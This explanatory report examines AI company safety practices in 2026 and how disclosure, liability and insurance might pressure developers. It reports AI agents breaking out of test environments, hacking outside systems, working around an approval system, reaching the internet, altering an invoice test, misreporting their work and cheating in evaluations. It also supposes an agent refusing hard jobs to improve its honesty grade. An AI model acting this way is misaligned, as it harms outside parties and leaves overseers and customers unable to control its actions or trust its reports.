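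The investigation can't show whether haste was to blame, because METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the question of how good the safeguards were. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the safeguards, because testers can't measure how dangerous a model would be without its restraints if it refuses to attack anything. The incident therefore happened during safety testing, and a company that ran more such tests without containing them better might have more incidents.

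METR took no payment from OpenAI, but some readers still found its inquiry too limited. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one objected that the investigators had relied on AI to analyse the records, specifically on a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. Another replied that OpenAI had at least invited the investigators back twice when their first two days were too short.

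### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI responded with safeguards that delayed training and required more computing power. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately stopped some work on its research computers, then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Monitoring the models now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

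That figure is the closest thing to a published safety budget, but it is the company's own estimate and covers only monitoring. It is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost OpenAI $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also had early evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework says OpenAI will halt development of such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards, but OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under stricter controls. The framework also said OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model became that dangerous, but in August it was still planning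 the update. The safeguards had fallen behind the models. Crowding out could explain this, but so could models improving faster than anyone expected.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls the company had adopted since then. According to the report, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

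Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Nolan (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that Anthropic, too, had temporarily stopped some advanced training. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

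Most of these changes protect against models that customers never see. A company could make them and still rush the tests on a product, so they are consistent with the reports that OpenAI's testers had only days to check o3. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who suspects that the tests companies publish before a release "maybe have not been representative" of how they use the model themselves.

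Some benefits may still reach customers. In August, OpenAI said it was applying more of its alignment methods throughout training, including methods that teach models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. This may be one reason GPT-6.2 Astra cheated so rarely in Gray Swan's scenarios, but no study has tested that.

### What prompted each change

The timing gives some idea of what moved the companies, though events that come close together needn't be connected.

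| Change in 2026 | What came before it | Models it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes a governance framework (May) | New legal requirements in California and the EU | Released and internal |
| OpenAI stops staff from using a new model (July) | The model worked around an approval system | Internal |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and evidence about Astra | Internal, including some meant for release |
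| OpenAI pauses again (September) | A research model reached the internet | Internal |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in evaluations (October) | Claude's actions on real websites | Internal |

Lawmakers prompted the first of these changes. OpenAI (2026) presented the governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit the new requirements, so the framework may have changed what the company published more than how it operated. The other four changes directly followed incidents. In July, for example, OpenAI explained that each step a model took could look acceptable while the full sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company turned such incidents into new tests.

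None of the changes followed a known loss of customers. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack hadn't affected its customers' data or its products, and it kept working on those products during the August pause. It may have feared losing customers later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust AI enough to adopt it, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument. Lehane was addressing lawmakers on the company's behalf, so this is weak evidence of what persuaded the engineers to stop.

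The companies were also preparing to sell shares, which could lead to more safety testing or less. Investors dislike scandals, but *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in September that the company wouldn't go public this year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic filed to sell shares the following month.

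### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, the heads of several rival companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay saying that companies needed to pace their progress, and Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis then agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These statements of intention are better evidence of what the companies want than of what they have done.

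Staff may have influenced this consensus more than customers did. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that it came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the dangers of AI. Politicians had also noticed, and Berkowitz suggests that companies hoped to avoid a crackdown on terms they hadn't chosen. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know their statements were a bid to capture regulators or an election-season trick.

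Part of the plan didn't require rivals to agree. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would do this work, including METR and Apollo Research. Hosting evaluators takes a company little time, however, so this promise was easier to keep than a promise to slow down.

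Slowing down alone is harder. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. Similarly, the leader in the race model can take only as much care as its lead allows. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" at present. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the cooperation itself, because a few commercially aligned companies would write the rules under a waiver from competition law.

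OpenAI has since made the critics' point about itself. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, reports the company's argument that a lab which holds back on its own can lose ground, and its remark that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage. But rivalry evidently didn't stop OpenAI from pausing twice, briefly, after serious incidents. It is unclear whether rivalry would allow a six-month pause, or one before anything had gone wrong.

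### The figures nobody has published

Even good data on testing time could mislead. Suppose a company used to release one model a year and had ten people test it for 26 weeks, a total of 260 person-weeks. It now releases eight models a year and has forty people test each for one week, a total of 320 person-weeks.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in a year | 1 | 8 |
| Weeks of work on each model | 260 | 40 |
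| Weeks of work in a year | 260 | 320 |

The company's claim that it had increased total testing by 23% would be true, and so would a critic's complaint that each of the eight models got 85% less. Which of them had the better case would depend on how different the models were. If seven were small updates, much of the earlier testing would still apply, but not if each model could do things the last one couldn't.

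To tell whether rivalry reduces safety work, researchers would need figures like these for several companies over several years, with the share of computing power and money spent on safety. They would also need to know how long testers had the final version of each model and how often a bad result delayed a launch. A company that never delays a launch may have excellent models, or its testers may lack the power to stop a launch. Separate figures for internal models would show whether the 2026 controls added to pre-release testing or took staff and computers from it.

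## Whether disclosure, liability and insurance can supply the missing pressure

A company that tests a new model for one week instead of four rarely loses customers over it, because customers can't see the difference and the harm may fall on other people. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same problem in American meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries competed by neglecting safety while others bore the cost of accidents, and they stopped competing this way once regulation shifted that cost to them.

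Steamboat passengers in the 1830s could see which boat was fastest, but they couldn't judge how safe its boiler was. Higher steam pressure made a boat faster and its boiler more likely to burst. A captain who kept the pressure low lost passengers to one who didn't, so even captains who feared explosions had a reason to raise it. In 1838 Congress required inspections, but it didn't specify how inspectors should test a boiler, and the boat's owner paid their fee. Explosions continued until and after 1852, when Congress set a maximum pressure, told inspectors to test each boiler above its working pressure, and required pilots and engineers to have licences. Rival captains now faced the same limit, so those who kept to it lost far fewer passengers. Deaths fell in the following years, although the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865 killed more than 1,100 people.

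Governments can set standards and send inspectors, as Congress did, or make companies pay for the harm they cause. They can also just tell buyers what they are getting and leave the rest to the market.

### Why good sellers sometimes keep quiet

In theory, good sellers will prove their quality even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies sell coding agents whose work reports are accurate 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. If none of them publishes its figure, buyers expect the average, 70%, from each. The best company gains by publishing. Buyers then expect 65% from the other four, so the company with 80% publishes too, and buyers expect 60% from the remaining three. This continues until only the worst company hasn't published, and buyers can infer its quality from that.

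Economists use the term "unraveling" for the process in which sellers voluntarily disclose their quality because buyers take silence as a bad sign. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists the assumptions behind it. Publishing must cost nothing, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must care about quality, know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. If publishing is expensive, only the better sellers do it. If buyers assume that a silent seller is about average, low-quality sellers can hide by staying silent.

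Some of the other reasons sellers stay silent apply well to AI companies. Cigarette makers didn't advertise that one brand was less harmful than another, because that would have reminded smokers that every brand was harmful. An AI company may similarly not want to advertise that its agent cheats in only 4% of runs. Sellers may also avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results. A law that made AI companies report every deceptive behaviour they found could similarly discourage them from testing for it, unless the law also required testing.

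### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but customers didn't see the results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window, with an A for a score of at least 90, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Because inspectors arrived at random times and some cities required restaurants to display hygiene grade cards months before others did, restaurants came under the new rules on different dates. This made it easier to separate the effect of the cards from that of other changes.

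Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not change when they became cleaner or dirtier. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised the revenue of A-grade restaurants by 5.7% and of B-grade restaurants by 0.7%, while C-grade restaurants lost 1%. Hygiene scores there rose by 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored. Where display was voluntary, scores rose by 3.9%. This might support the theory of unraveling, but Jin and Leslie warn that those restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

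They also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, and officials around the world cited this figure when they introduced grades of their own. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) casts doubt on it. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards arrived, and admissions were already falling from that peak. The original method also produced the same apparent effect in southern counties that had not changed their grading.

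Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion but agreed that the decline was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the end of an outbreak seems a simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. So the cards probably made customers respond to hygiene, but it is unclear whether fewer people fell ill.

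Grades can also lose their meaning. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York, a good score did little to predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and disputes over grades took inspectors away from more serious hazards.

How a grade reaches customers also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent warning for the worst restaurants reduced intention to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to earn a second warning.

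### What a grade for honesty would measure

Inspectors could check coding agents as hygiene inspectors check restaurant kitchens, by looking at the work done for real customers. They would sample real jobs, with the customers' permission, and compare each agent's final report with the record of its actions, as Yang and colleagues did. An agent's grade could be the share of its reports that contain no false or unsupported claims.

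Sycophancy would need a different test, because there is no record to check the answer against. An inspector could show a chatbot several restaurant budgets twice each, once as the work of someone confident of success and once as that of someone doubtful, and count how often its verdict changed.

Companies could raise either score without making their products more honest, for example by training on near-copies of the test, as in Anthropic's experiments. An agent could also avoid the jobs on which it tends to cheat. Suppose it makes false reports on 1% of 80 easy jobs and 30% of 20 hard ones, or 6.8% overall. If it refuses 15 of the hard jobs, its rate on the remaining 85 falls to 2.7%, although it is still as likely to misreport any job it accepts. Dranove and Jin describe hospitals that may have improved their report cards similarly, by avoiding the sickest patients.

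Inspectors could count refusals and keep changing the tests, but a company might still neglect whatever the grade left out. Leslie himself warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were wrong (quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

Inspectors can also have a conflict of interest, depending on who pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts, a combination regulators later banned. An organisation that grades AI models and also sells tests to their developers has a milder version of this conflict. Grades are also of little use when nearly all the products are bad, as with the accuracy labels in the simulated market.

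### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability can help people who never bought the product, because it lets them claim their losses from the firm responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The order was against the airline, so whoever supplied the chatbot would face pressure only if the airline complained, switched suppliers or had a contract that passed on the cost. Liability also works less well for small losses, because a shopper overcharged by fifty cents won't sue. A lawyer might take the case for a million such shoppers if the courts let them sue together.

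Courts can also hold a company to a higher standard than its rivals meet. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court held the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can gain legal force in the same way. If automated researchers can now reduce known kinds of deception cheaply, a court might one day ask why a provider hadn't used them.

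This works only while the firm can pay. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution that costs $500 million would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society gains from the precaution. But a firm worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, and its expected loss is only $100 million. It will decline the precaution even if every court works perfectly. In general, a firm that cares only about money will pay for a precaution that removes the risk if

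*c* ≤ *p* × min(*H*, *A*),

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *A* the firm's assets.

| Firm's assets | Its expected loss | Does the $500 million precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | No |
| $500 billion | $500 million | It breaks even |
| $1 trillion or more | $1 billion | Yes |

Lawyers call a firm in the first row judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental damage. He doubts that it matters much for the largest AI developers if the damages are around $20 billion, because companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers would reach the limit of what they can pay sooner. Damages from everyday deceptive behaviour rarely come near that limit, and the difficulty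 in those cases is usually getting anyone to bring a claim.

### What insurers check and what they exclude

An insured firm has less reason to prevent accidents because its insurer pays for them, but this gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. The insurer can charge careless firms more, make them pay the first part of any loss, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when such efforts outweigh the firms' loss of caution.

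Trout expects insurance to help most with disasters that strike outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes. Customers can't punish a company much for that risk, and its founders may be overconfident about it. He sees less room for improvement on harm to customers, because lost sales already put some pressure on the company. So even a supporter of regulation by insurance wouldn't expect it to do much about an agent that fakes tests. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his research.

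He proposes a law that would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, since such an insurer would have little independence.

Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI failures. When Trout wrote, brokers expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI failures seen so far, such as invented facts. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and state regulators had approved no product to replace the lost cover. Exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and those that cover professional mistakes, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many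 other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

An insurance exclusion for AI could strengthen market pressure, because a deploying firm that must pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose an honest model. But this only works if the firm knows it has lost its cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviewed the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, who thinks most firms that have lost cover don't know it.

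Some insurers sell cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has for years offered policies that pay out if a system performs worse than its maker promised. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. This would give someone other than the customer a financial reason to catch an agent's false reports, provided the policy covered the resulting damage.

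Large, rare disasters are much harder to insure. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover for one company at about $20 billion, and ordinary policies exclude losses from warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. In the trillion-dollar example, an accurately priced $20 billion policy would cost the firm about $20 million. Even if the law required the firm to buy this policy, the precaution would still cost the firm far more than it saved.

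No one would know whether the premium for a rare disaster was accurate, either. An insurer with 10,000 chatbot policies and a 2% claim rate sees about 200 claims a year, so it can soon tell if it is charging too little. But a disaster with a 0.1% yearly risk has a 98% chance of not happening in twenty years, and one with a 0.5% yearly risk still has a 90% chance of not happening. The right premium for the second is five times as high, yet the insurer could hardly tell from twenty years without a disaster which risk it was covering. AI models also change every few months, and one fault can affect thousands of customers at once.

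### The rules now in force or on their way

Most of the new laws help someone notice a problem, which is the second step in getting from a false report to a repair, but fewer make the problem expensive for the company.

| Rule | What it does | Link it mainly strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers | Noticing the behaviour |
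| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | Noticing, but by the state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Requires annual independent audits from 2028 | Noticing, and checking the repair |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Lets the European Commission test general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines | Noticing, and losing money |
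| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Demands documents and testimony about possible consumer protection violations | Noticing, and possibly losing money |

The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm Davis Polk notes that they must follow their safety frameworks as well as publish them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). At its third-quarter 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and IRMI, an insurance reference publisher, points out that people who are harmed can't sue under it.

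The European fines are much larger. The Commission can demand up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (August 2026). For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. A one-in-ten chance of such a fine would justify spending $200 million to avoid it. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents broke out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research of this kind.

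These laws are mainly about catastrophes. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer in New York must report a model that deceives it only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent that altered the retailer's invoice test would not have to be reported. Customers wouldn't learn much from the reports anyway, because they are confidential (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). Illinois's audits may be more useful to customers if the auditors publish enough detail. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

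The FTC's inquiry is the closest fit for everyday deceptive behaviour. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which might well apply if a company advertised an agent as reliable while knowing that it often misreported its work. The FTC has not yet accused either company of this, and an inquiry can end without a penalty.

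Enforcement also requires staff. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate AI unit in November.

### Whether strict rules protect the largest companies

Rules can also do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor find it credible that existing regulation of high-risk AI is burdensome enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy". If a hospital has to wait three years for a better diagnostic tool, it keeps making mistakes that the tool would have prevented.

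Large companies may even welcome such requirements, because the cost is a larger share of smaller competitors' revenue. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their sales. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its recent rate.

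The $500 million threshold partly answers this objection because it exempts the smallest developers. The history of the New York law also makes it less likely that the industry wanted strict rules. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from technology companies, the final text required less of developers than the version the legislature had passed. The companies may still have preferred a mild law to none, especially one that resembled California's.

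Safety rules don't always slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that fear of accidents provoked a backlash against nuclear power that severely limited its use in many countries, so an industry can lose more from distrust than from inspections. Reliable information can also help newcomers. Dranove and Jin repeat the common view that good reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. Similar reviews could help a little-known company sell an honest coding agent.
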